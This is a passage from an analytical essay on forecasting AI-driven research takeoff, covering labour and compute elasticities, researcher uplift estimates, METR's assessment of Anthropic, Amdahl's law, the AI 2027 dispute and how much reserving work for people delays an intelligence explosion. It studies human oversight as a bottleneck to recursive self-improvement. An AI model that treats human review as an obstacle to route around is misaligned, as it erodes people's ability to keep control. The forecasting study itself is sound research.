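Many forecasts rely on judgement instead. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a share of 0.55 and compute a share of 0.45. Kwa's smaller forecasting model, published by METR, gives labour a share of 0.12 to 0.35. The table compares these with the estimates from OpenAI's budget and assumes constant returns throughout.

| Basis of the estimate | α | ζ | Labour needed to double R, with compute fixed | R with 1,000 times the compute and the same people |
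|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's judgement | 0.55 | 0.45 | 3.5 times | 22 |
| OpenAI's 2024 salaries and research compute | 0.41 | 0.59 | 5.4 times | 58 |
| Ho and Whitfill's central estimate | 0.33 | 0.67 | 8 times | 100 |
| OpenAI's 2024 budget, counting most training spending as experiments | 0.16 | 0.84 | 70 times | 320 |
| Kwa's range | 0.12–0.35 | 0.65–0.88 | 7–320 times | 90–440 |

Ho and Whitfill's estimate is near the top of Kwa's range. Greenblatt's value for labour is higher than any of the budget estimates unless hiring has large hidden costs.

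Part of the disagreement may be about what "labour" means. In a July 2026 note, Kwa distinguishes making every researcher work faster from having more researchers. A company whose staff think ten times as fast gets more done than one with ten times the staff, because the larger staff would duplicate work and wait for each other. Greenblatt's 0.55 applies to the speed of researchers. No company can buy faster researchers, so a budget share measures the value of hiring more of them and should give a lower figure.

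The difference matters for a personnel bottleneck because the number of people is the input that grows slowly. This is a reason to use an α closer to the budget estimates for the human part of the work, and a higher α for AI labour that is faster as well as more numerous. The small model has a single α, so it cannot use different values for the two.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. It measures how much L has grown, so it cannot by itself give α, which measures how much L matters. But forecasters need it to know how much labour AI already supplies, and it can help them test a value of α against the observed speed of progress.

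Kwa asked what the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported implies about research output as a whole. Suppose that researchers spent a share s of their time coding before AI, that AI multiplies their code by M, and that it does nothing for the rest of their work. Combining code and other work in Cobb-Douglas form gives an uplift U:

U = M^s

With M at 8 and s at one half, U is about 2.8.

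Using a CES function changes the estimate surprisingly little, because researchers reallocate their time. If coding and other work are complements, with a σ of 0.5, researchers shift time to other work as coding gets faster. Producing eight times as much code then requires AI to make coding about 23 times faster, and the uplift is 2.75. If the two kinds of work are close substitutes, with a σ of 3, researchers code nearly all day. AI then needs to make coding only 4.2 times faster, and the uplift is 3.07. Kwa calls this similarity a coincidence, since the estimate is insensitive to σ only when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4.

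The uplift is much more sensitive to s, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa set s to one half because that was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, and said that a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift would be 1.9 if s were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%.

The same data help show how AI work and human work combine. If coding and the rest of research were strict complements, and each took half of a researcher's time, faster coding could at most double the amount of code, yet the amount rose eightfold. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that coding now takes less than 17% of researchers' time. If σ is 0.5 and people do everything else unaided, instant and perfect coding could make a researcher at most four times as productive, or ten times if σ is 0.7.

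These estimates depend on whether a line of AI code is worth as much as a line of human code. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by the trial's central estimate of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in code after adjusting for the extra lines. Kwa combined this with a model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which lowered the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

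Researchers also use AI to write things they would not have written by hand, such as a web page for watching an experiment run, and some may code more because they now enjoy it. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thought the real increase in code might be only about 2.5-fold, and wrote that the argument would then fail. Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 1.6 in that case. If AI also makes the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times faster, the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

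Other measurements of uplift also have problems. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the measure. Self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. Kwa recalls that developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

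Trials that forbid AI on some tasks are becoming impractical, because developers hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most. METR (2026) therefore described the result of a later developer trial as probably a lower bound. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead gave every participant AI and randomly assigned the model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design measures how much more one model helps than another on one narrow task, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

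### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic starts from the speed of AI progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures for benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

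The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges the rate to be about twice the historical one, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times.

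METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, and they have moved their forecasts earlier as a result. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year.

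The benchmark trend has another possible explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and no one credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from reasoning models a year later. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up, so outsiders cannot tell how well they answer this objection.

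If METR is right, the uplift to researchers must be much larger than the speed-up in progress. Cotra (2026) estimates this uplift in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so doubling the pace of capabilities progress through software alone would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally (α = 0.5), the labour uplift has to be the square of that, or roughly 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace for several months takes still more labour. Cotra guesses that the current uplift is about 10-fold, close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report.

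With compute fixed, a labour uplift of U multiplies research input by U^α, so knowing both the uplift and the resulting speed-up in software would also give α. A 12-fold uplift and a two- to threefold speed-up give an α between 0.28 and 0.44, which fits the estimates from OpenAI's budget. Kwa's uplift of 2.8 with the same speed-up would give an α between 0.67 and just over 1, though constant returns rule out values above 1. Kwa's figure describes the spring of 2026 and covers only coding, so it may well be too low for October.

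Allowing for the ideas already used up would raise α, because the same growth now takes more research input. But if Anthropic also bought more compute for its researchers, as Tadepalli argues it had strong reason to do, α would be lower, because labour would account for less of the growth. The weights will remain uncertain until someone publishes a reliable measure of uplift and figures for Anthropic's experimental compute.

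### Work that still needs people

Even a perfect estimate of α would leave open how much of it belongs to people. Suppose that research labour consists of many tasks combined in Cobb-Douglas form, with each task weighted by the share of researchers' time it took before AI. If AI can do a fraction f of that work without people, then

α_H = α · (1 − f)

If α is 0.55, AI that could do all the coding and nothing else would make f one half and α_H about 0.28. If AI could do nine tenths of the work, α_H would be 0.055. The task weights have to come from how researchers spent their time before AI, because once AI takes over a task, people spend their hours on the remaining ones. A survey of how researchers spend their time now would make the human part look like the whole job.

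People still seem to matter for creativity and judgement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that he and his colleagues found AI agents limited in both when doing open-ended research. He accepts that AI could soon overcome these limits.

METR's findings inside Anthropic are similar. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. These findings are compatible because AI can keep making people more productive for some time before it can do without them.

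Anthropic has published a chart showing how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. The share at Level 4 is rising, while the share at Level 5, the highest, is still zero. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

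Narayanan objects to reading the chart this way. Level 5 seems to mean that AI does a task by itself, and Narayanan argues that even if every task reached it, people would still have work to do between tasks. A company can hand AI any work it understands well enough to specify. People are left with what Narayanan calls "interstitial tasks", which are hard to formalise but still essential. In research, these might include noticing that two projects are answering the same question, or that a benchmark has stopped measuring anything useful.

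Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. AI writes almost all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. The precedent is weaker for AI research if METR is right about Anthropic, where AI also writes most of the code and progress seems to have doubled.

The argument is still a good reason not to estimate f from a chart of tasks. If the chart leaves out the work between tasks, f can reach 100% while α_H stays above zero. The choice of level matters just as much, because f is high and rising if a forecaster counts Level 4 as automated, but zero if they require Level 5.

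Some human work will also remain because people choose to keep it. Narayanan thinks a human bottleneck is good because it gives people enough points of contact with the process to stay in control. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Improvements in models will shrink the part of α_H that comes from AI's limitations, but not the part that comes from such rules. If α is 0.55 and a company reserves a tenth of its research labour for people, α_H cannot fall below 0.055.

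## Adding a personnel bottleneck and measuring the delay

Reserving a tenth of research labour for people could delay a company by weeks or years, depending on how far its software has to improve, how quickly ideas get harder to find and how fast it adds chips. The small model can estimate the delay once it has separate terms for human and AI labour.

### Splitting labour between people and AI

Research input now has three parts:

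R = L_H^(α_H) · L_AI^(α − α_H) · C^ζ

L_H is human labour and L_AI is AI labour, each relative to its level at the starting date. Their exponents add up to α, so the split changes how much each kind of labour matters but not how much labour matters overall.

Suppose the number of people never changes, so L_H stays at 1. AI labour again grows in step with software efficiency, so L_AI equals S. If compute is fixed too, research input is S^(α − α_H). Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, which divides the growth rate by S^β. The result is

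growth rate of S = g0 · S^ε, where ε = α − α_H − β

Here g0 is the growth rate at the starting date. The earlier examples set it to 100% a year. Progress accelerates if ε is positive and slows if ε is negative. If ε is zero, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

To get the time to an N-fold gain, add up the time that software spends at each level on the way. A small gain dS takes dS / (g0 · S^(1+ε)) years, and the sum from S = 1 to S = N is

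T = (1 − N^(−ε)) / (ε · g0)

When ε is exactly zero, this becomes T = ln N / g0.

### A thousandfold gain on fixed compute

The main example takes α = 0.55 and ζ = 0.45 from Greenblatt's formula. Software efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year (g0 = ln 5, or about 1.61), between the threefold and tenfold yearly gains in the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. Takeoff ends when software is 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, or after about ten doublings. The difficulty exponent β is 0.4.

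That value of β favours faster AI progress than the earlier estimates, which were close to 1. With it, the loop accelerates when AI does all the labour, so the example can show how human work affects that acceleration.

| α_H | Share of labour that needs people | ε | First doubling | Last doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.15 | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | 2.7 years |
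| 0.15 | 27% | 0 | 5.2 months | 5.2 months | 4.3 years |
| 0.35 | 64% | −0.2 | 5.5 months | 19 months | 9.3 years |
| 0.55 | 100% | −0.4 | 6.0 months | 6.0 years | 23 years |

All four versions start at the same speed, because the model measures labour relative to the starting date. After one doubling they are about a month apart, so it would be very hard to tell from the first half-year of software progress which version was right. The differences come almost entirely from the later doublings. If people do all the labour, the last doubling takes a quarter of the 23 years.

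The top row is probably too fast, since its last doubling takes less time than a frontier training run can.

Acceleration continues as long as α_H is below α − β, which is 0.15 here. The company that reserves a tenth of its labour for people is well under that limit. It reaches the thousandfold gain in 3.1 years, less than six months later than a company with no human work.

### Why the delay grows faster than the human share

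Raising α_H from 0.15 to 0.35 adds 5 years to the takeoff. Raising it by the same amount again, to 0.55, adds nearly 14.

Part of the reason is that AI labour cannot help with the human part of the work, which stays at the same speed while the rest of the process gets faster. At software level S, research is slower by a factor of S^(α_H) than it would be if AI did everything. With α_H at 0.35, that factor is 1 at the start, 2.2 when software has improved tenfold, 5 at a hundredfold and 11 at a thousandfold.

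Human work also weakens the feedback loop, because slower research means worse software, and worse software means fewer AI researchers on the same chips. We can separate the two effects by supposing that a company with a personnel bottleneck had the AI workforce of a company without one. That workforce grows a thousandfold in 2.7 years and then stops growing. With α_H at 0.15, the company would reach the milestone in 3.4 years with that workforce, compared with 4.3 years using its own software. With α_H at 0.35, the times would be 7.2 and 9.3 years. The weaker loop therefore causes a little over half the delay in the first case and about a third in the second.

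Cunningham and colleagues draw AI progress as a network in which each arrow is an elasticity, and calculate the strength of each feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. In the small model, one loop runs directly from existing software to new software, with a strength of 1 − β, or 0.6. Another runs through AI labour, with a strength of α − α_H. With no human work, the total is 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15, and any human-only elasticity (α_H) reduces it by the same amount.

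Their rough calibration suggests that the real loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration. They find that it would be strong enough if each one-unit gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%, or roughly 60% of the strength needed, though it has been rising. In the main example, the loop through AI labour has the same relative strength when α_H is about 0.31, which gives a takeoff of nearly 8 years on fixed compute. This comparison matches only the overall strength of the loop, since their calibration implies a β nearer 1.

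### What changes when compute grows

Few forecasters expect compute to stay fixed for 23 years. If experimental compute instead grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Kwa assumed until 2029, research input also rises. With ζ at 0.45, this compute growth multiplies research input by 2.6^0.45, or 1.54, every year, on top of whatever AI labour adds.

A calendar year then contains more research than a year at the starting level of compute. The first year is worth 1.25 of those fixed-compute years, the second 1.9, the third 3 and the fifth 7. If k is the continuous growth rate that compute adds to research input, then k = ζ · ln 2.6, or 0.43, and t calendar years are worth (e^(kt) − 1)/k fixed-compute years. Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives the new length of takeoff:

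t = ln(1 + k·T) / k

| α_H | Takeoff, fixed compute | Takeoff, growing compute | Delay due to people, fixed compute | Delay due to people, growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 years | 1.8 years | None | None |
| 0.15 | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 0.35 | 9.3 years | 3.7 years | 6.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.55 | 23 years | 5.6 years | 20 years | 3.8 years |

Growing compute shortens the slowest takeoff by three quarters and the fastest by only a third, because a slow takeoff lasts long enough to benefit from the years when compute is most plentiful. Growing compute therefore hides much of the personnel bottleneck's effect. A forecaster who saw only the third column might conclude that it hardly matters whether AI can do research labour, since doing without it adds less than four years.

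But the forecasts now depend on very different amounts of hardware. Before the milestone, compute grows about fivefold in the fast takeoff and 200-fold in the slowest, which requires far more money for chips and electricity to run them. If compute stopped growing after two years, the takeoff with no human work would be unaffected because it would already be over. Takeoff would lengthen from 3.7 to 4.6 years with α_H at 0.35, and from 5.6 to more than 10 years with α_H at 0.55.

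The calculation assumes that all the new chips go to experiments. If the company also used new chips to run proportionally more AI researchers, the four takeoffs would last 1.3, 1.8, 3.1 and 5.6 years. The last figure does not change because AI does none of the labour in that case. Relying on human labour would cause a larger proportional delay under this assumption, since more chips would add AI labour but no human labour.

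By contrast, assuming a fixed staff overstates the delay, since leading labs have been hiring fast. If staff doubled every year and new hires were as productive as existing staff, takeoff at α_H = 0.35 would take 2.9 years instead of 3.7. A personnel bottleneck is much milder for a company that can still hire at that pace, though reviewers who know its systems well may be harder to find than other staff.

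A higher β changes the totals much more than it changes this pattern. If β is 1 and compute is fixed, a thousandfold gain would take about 30 years without human work and about 620 years with human labour alone. If compute grows, these times fall to 6 and 13 years.

### Amdahl's law and the ceiling on labour

The main example uses a Cobb-Douglas function, so enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of people. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors, is much less forgiving. If AI takes over a fraction f of research work and does it s times faster, while the rest goes at its old speed, then

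overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

With f at 0.9, AI that works 10 times faster makes the whole process 5.3 times faster. AI that works 100 times faster makes it 9.2 times faster, close to the limit of 10.

This treats research as a fixed set of tasks. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get bigger machines usually take on bigger problems and spend a larger share of the work on the part the machines do well. Similarly, if code took almost no effort to produce, an AI company could move towards research that needs a lot of code and few human decisions.

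Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a human ceiling that allows for some of this flexibility. In the model, AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, and the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ between 0 and 1. This σ describes how well more of one research task makes up for less of another, so it may differ from the σ between labour and compute.

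Suppose that AI labour is unlimited. People leave every task that AI can do and spread themselves over the remaining 1 − f, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people as before. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, that is ten times as many. The abundance of AI work on the other tasks also makes up for part of the remaining shortage, which adds a further factor of 1/(1 − f)^(σ/(1−σ)). Multiplying the two factors gives the most effective labour that a fixed human workforce L can support:

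maximum effective labour = L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × L | 2.8 × L | 4 × L |
| 90% | 10 × L | 32 × L | 100 × L |
| 99% | 100 × L | 1,000 × L | 10,000 × L |

The column for σ = 0 is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI. Even modest substitution between tasks raises the ceiling a lot. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy, the ceiling at 90% automation is about 370 times L. No one has measured σ for research tasks, and Tadepalli's range runs from 0 to 0.83.

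It also takes a lot of AI labour to get near the ceiling. Effective labour can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour, so the ceiling hardly matters when AI labour is scarce. With f at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, effective labour is 10 times L when AI supplies 9 times as much labour as people do, 55 times L at 100 times as much, and 93 times L at 1,000 times as much.

These limits apply to labour, which is only one input to research. With α at 0.55 and fixed compute, ceilings of 10, 32 and 100 on labour limit research input to 3.5, 6.7 and 13 times its starting level. Suppose a company began with human labour alone and gained unlimited AI labour on the first day, but AI could never do more than 90% of the tasks. With β at 0.4, a thousandfold gain would take at least 6.5 years if σ were 0, 3.5 years if σ were 1/3, and 1.8 years if σ were 0.5. The Cobb-Douglas version, with a tenth of labour reserved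 for people, gave 3.1 years. That estimate is too short if research tasks are strong complements and the automated share stays at 90%, but the ceiling does not rule it out at σ = 0.5.

In Tadepalli's model, the automated share keeps rising without ever reaching 100%, and the ceiling rises with it. An intelligence explosion can still happen if the human-only share shrinks fast enough and AI labour grows fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, the work that only people can do limits research. The company has to spread the same AI workforce over more work if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient.

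Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human-only share shrinks. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time, and it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend due to more training compute. In the resulting baseline estimate, doubling cumulative research effort raises the human ceiling about 11-fold but makes AI labour only about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress accelerating.

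Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their ranges of uncertainty. The human ceiling rose too slowly for an explosion in about 15% of them, while efficiency grew too slowly in 44%. On these numbers, people are less likely to be the lasting bottleneck than the supply of AI labour. But the estimate relies on 96 tasks having the same spread of lengths as the tasks in AI research, and the model leaves out compute for experiments. The model also assumes that people hand over each task once AI can do it. If a company reserved a fixed share of tasks for people, the ceiling would eventually stop rising, and an explosion could not continue in this model however capable AI became. In the Cobb-Douglas version, an explosion could continue as long as α_H stayed below α − β.

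### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from matching the best human coders to superintelligence in less than a year. Critics argued that it ignored Amdahl's law. The reasoning behind its takeoff comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which estimates how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, with no growth in training compute, and then how much AI would speed up that work.

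A "superhuman coder" matches the best human coder on the coding tasks in AI research, but is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets the same standard for a researcher's whole job. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, people alone would need about 4 years to get from the first to the second. They would need another 19 years to reach an AI vastly better than the best researchers, and 95 more to reach one vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task. In the forecast, software progress is 5 times as fast at the first of these four milestones, 25 times at the second, 250 times at the third and 2,000 times at the fourth. With these speed-ups, the median time from the first milestone to the last was about a year.

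The first multiplier already includes a large bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would go about 100 times faster, but that people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. If coding took half of the original research time, Amdahl's law would allow only a twofold speed-up. They reached a multiplier of 5 by guessing how a company would reorganise if coding took so little time. It could concentrate its compute on the most valuable project, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruined a run and stop failing experiments early. They had no direct evidence for the size of these gains, and say that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

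They also replied to the objection that a task taking 10% of researchers' time limits the speed-up to tenfold. An AI might choose experiments far better than any person but do nothing to speed up carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. In their view, progress could still more than double, because researchers would learn more from each experiment, and better choices multiply the value of all the other work.

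*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* disputes this, arguing that AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other activities, and that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each. Choosing experiments well cannot make up for every slow step. By Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up would allow no more than one part in 2,000 of the original work to stay at human speed.

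Greenblatt replied that the milestones already rule out such slow steps. A superhuman AI researcher has to outperform people at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck, so an AI that is brilliant at most of the job but poor at the rest does not qualify. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But such broad milestones might take longer to reach. Lifland said that they cover everything researchers and engineers do at these companies to improve AI's research ability, though data collection probably needs separate treatment. The critic still doubted the very large speed-ups and wanted someone to list all the work involved in building a new model.

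The critic was right to withdraw the objection in that form. *AI 2027* did account for bottlenecks, and once AI can do every task, Amdahl's law is no longer a reason to expect people to slow it down. The remaining disagreement is about how soon AI can do every task and whether people will let it.

More labour alone can produce the largest multipliers only if the human share of tasks becomes tiny. In Greenblatt's formula with fixed compute, a 250-fold speed-up in software progress needs about 23,000 times as much effective labour. Tadepalli's ceiling allows this only if people keep less than 0.7% of the tasks at σ = 0.5, or less than 0.005% at σ = 0. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this limit by expecting AI to get far more out of each experiment, which they treat as a separate multiplier. That gain depends on letting AI choose the experiments, which a company that wants to keep control of its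 research might reserve for people.

### Setting the human share in a forecast

In the main example with fixed compute, the model gives a takeoff of 4.3 years if people must do 27% of the labour and 9.3 years if they must do 64%. In both cases, takeoff lengthens by a larger percentage than the human share. Lengthening it by only 27% and 64% would give 3.4 and 4.4 years.

No other fixed percentage would work either, because the delay depends on how much software has to improve. Human labour alone takes about twice as long as AI labour to produce a tenfold gain, but almost nine times as long to produce a thousandfold gain. For small gains, the proportional rule can even overstate the delay. A tenfold gain takes only 18% longer when people do 27% of the labour. The rule is also roughly accurate when the human share is small and compute is growing. Under those conditions, reserving a tenth of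 labour for people lengthens the thousandfold takeoff by 12%, or about two and a half months.

A forecast can also lose its personnel bottleneck by default if the automated share rises to 100% as soon as AI is capable enough. Suppose α_H is 0.35 until software has improved tenfold, and AI then takes over all the remaining work at once. On fixed compute, the thousandfold gain takes 3.3 years instead of 9.3. If people keep a tenth of the labour after the switch, it takes 3.7 years, and if they keep 27%, it takes 4.7. Most of the six-year difference therefore comes from assuming a large, early handover. Whether people's final share is zero or a tenth matters much less, at least under Cobb-Douglas.

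Of the work that people keep, α_H should include only bottleneck work, which Restrepo (2025) distinguishes from supplementary work in *We Won’t be Missed*. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both stay bounded. Approving every training run would be a bottleneck, while writing a company's blog posts about its research would probably be supplementary. A forecaster who included the hours spent on blog posts in α_H would then overstate the delay.

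Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do any work given enough compute and the supply of compute keeps growing. If people and compute go wherever they add most to output, AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, including in science. Technological progress then depends on the growth of compute, where it would otherwise be limited by population growth. People may keep some supplementary work, because automating it would not be worth the compute.

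A safety rule that reserves bottleneck work for people goes against this pressure, which increases during takeoff. In the main example with α_H at 0.15 and both compute and the number of people fixed, research input has grown 16-fold by the time software has improved a thousandfold. Each hour a reviewer takes then delays 16 times as much research as it did at the start.

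## Building a compute-only projection for comparison

To measure how much people delay a milestone, a forecaster needs a second projection in which people never hold research back. The obvious way to get one is to take people out of the formula for research input and keep compute, which requires deciding what to do with the formula's labour term.

In the main example, where compute grows 2.6-fold a year, three different projections could be called "compute-only". Takeoff lasts 1.8 years if AI does all the labour, 5.6 years if the forecaster deletes the labour term, and 3.3 years if the forecaster also raises compute's exponent to 1. With a human-only elasticity (α_H) of 0.35, takeoff lasts 3.7 years. People therefore seem to delay takeoff by about two years compared with the first projection, bring it forward by almost two years compared with the second, and delay it by about five months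 compared with the third.

### What happens to the labour term

All three projections have the form

growth rate of S = g0 · C^z · S^ε

Here z is the exponent on compute, and ε is again the elasticity of AI labour minus β, which is 0.4. The other inputs are the same as in the main example. The takeoff time on fixed compute, T, converts to calendar time, t, as before, except that k is now z · ln 2.6.

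| Treatment of labour | z | ε | T, fixed compute | k | t, growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the labour | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2.7 years | 0.43 | 1.8 years |
| Labour term deleted | 0.45 | −0.4 | 23 years | 0.43 | 5.6 years |
| Labour term deleted, compute's exponent raised to 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 23 years | 0.96 | 3.3 years |

If AI does all the labour, the exponent of 0.55 stays in the formula and the AI workforce grows with software efficiency. A forecaster can use this projection to estimate how soon the milestone would arrive if research never had to wait for a person. It is the right baseline for a personnel bottleneck because it changes only one thing, moving the human part of the labour elasticity to AI.

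Deleting the labour term gives the same forecast as assuming a fixed human staff with no help from AI, rather than removing the need for people. A workforce that never changes has L = 1, so L^0.55 is also 1. This is why the 5.6 years matches the slowest case in the earlier calculation. The projection is useful for estimating how much progress today's workforce could make with more chips. It is badly misleading as a baseline, because a company that relied entirely on people would appear to suffer no delay.

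A forecaster might raise compute's exponent to 1 so that doubling the only remaining input still doubles research. Because 0.55 and 0.45 add up to 1, this is the same as assuming that labour grows exactly as fast as compute:

C^0.55 · C^0.45 = C

The formula doesn't require that labour to come from AI. A company whose human staff grew 2.6-fold a year, roughly the pace of recent hiring at the leading labs, would get the same forecast. The labour could also come from AI running on the new chips, but only if AI researchers never needed less compute to run. Letting them need less as software improves shortens takeoff from 3.3 years to 1.3. So this projection shows what would happen if a company expanded its whole research operation in proportion to its chips, without better software also increasing its labour.

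### A published forecast with no labour term

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast METR's time horizon at 50% and 80% reliability, using a model in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. If compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency in their model soon grows ζ/β times as fast as compute, in the small model's notation. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, they conclude that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon.

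OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. In a compute-only projection based on them, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend suggests. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

Whitfill and colleagues state that this model rules out a software explosion, because neither human nor AI labour limits progress in it. Their forecast would stop being valid if such an explosion began. The forecast also depends partly on staffing, even though the model has no labour term, because it extrapolates the historical relationship between compute and time horizons, and OpenAI's staff was growing during that period too. It therefore works best if hiring slows along with compute growth, which they consider plausible because the same investment pays for both.

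An appendix adds a labour term and assumes that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation seems to give labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute, but correcting this would only bring the result closer to 50%.

All the labour in the appendix is human, so this doesn't mean that people would make little difference to takeoff. If AI did the labour, better software would add to it, and software efficiency would eventually grow ζ/(β − α) times as fast as compute, provided β was larger than α. With β at 1 and the weights of the main example, software efficiency would grow as fast as compute, compared with 0.45 times as fast for a fixed human staff. Even a feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion would therefore more than double the software progress that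 a given growth in compute can sustain.

### The square root of compute in *Agreements Have a Clock*

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is about how long rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. Its model of takeoff begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. An index of capability runs from 0 to 1 between them, and its speed is

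speed of capability gains = research productivity · (research compute)^0.5

The compute-only projection has no term for people. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute. Over an 18-month takeoff, compute grows eightfold, which makes research 2.8 times as fast. Research productivity also rises tenfold as AI becomes more capable, so research is 28 times as fast by the end. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), gives this 28-fold figure and describes both the square-root exponent and the tenfold gain as illustrative.

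The length of takeoff is an input to this model. Gan uses 18 months, from an example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the starting speed to match, at about 1.2% of the distance per month. The equation can then be solved again with the same starting speed but without one or both sources of acceleration.

| Research productivity | Compute | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | Doubles every six months | 18 months |
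| Stays fixed | Doubles every six months | 30 months |
| Rises tenfold | Stays fixed | 32 months |
| Stays fixed | Stays fixed | 81 months |

The square root alone would describe a fixed workforce, with labour and compute weighted equally. The productivity term adds AI's contribution to research, minus the effect of ideas getting harder to find. This term speeds up takeoff about as much as compute growth does.

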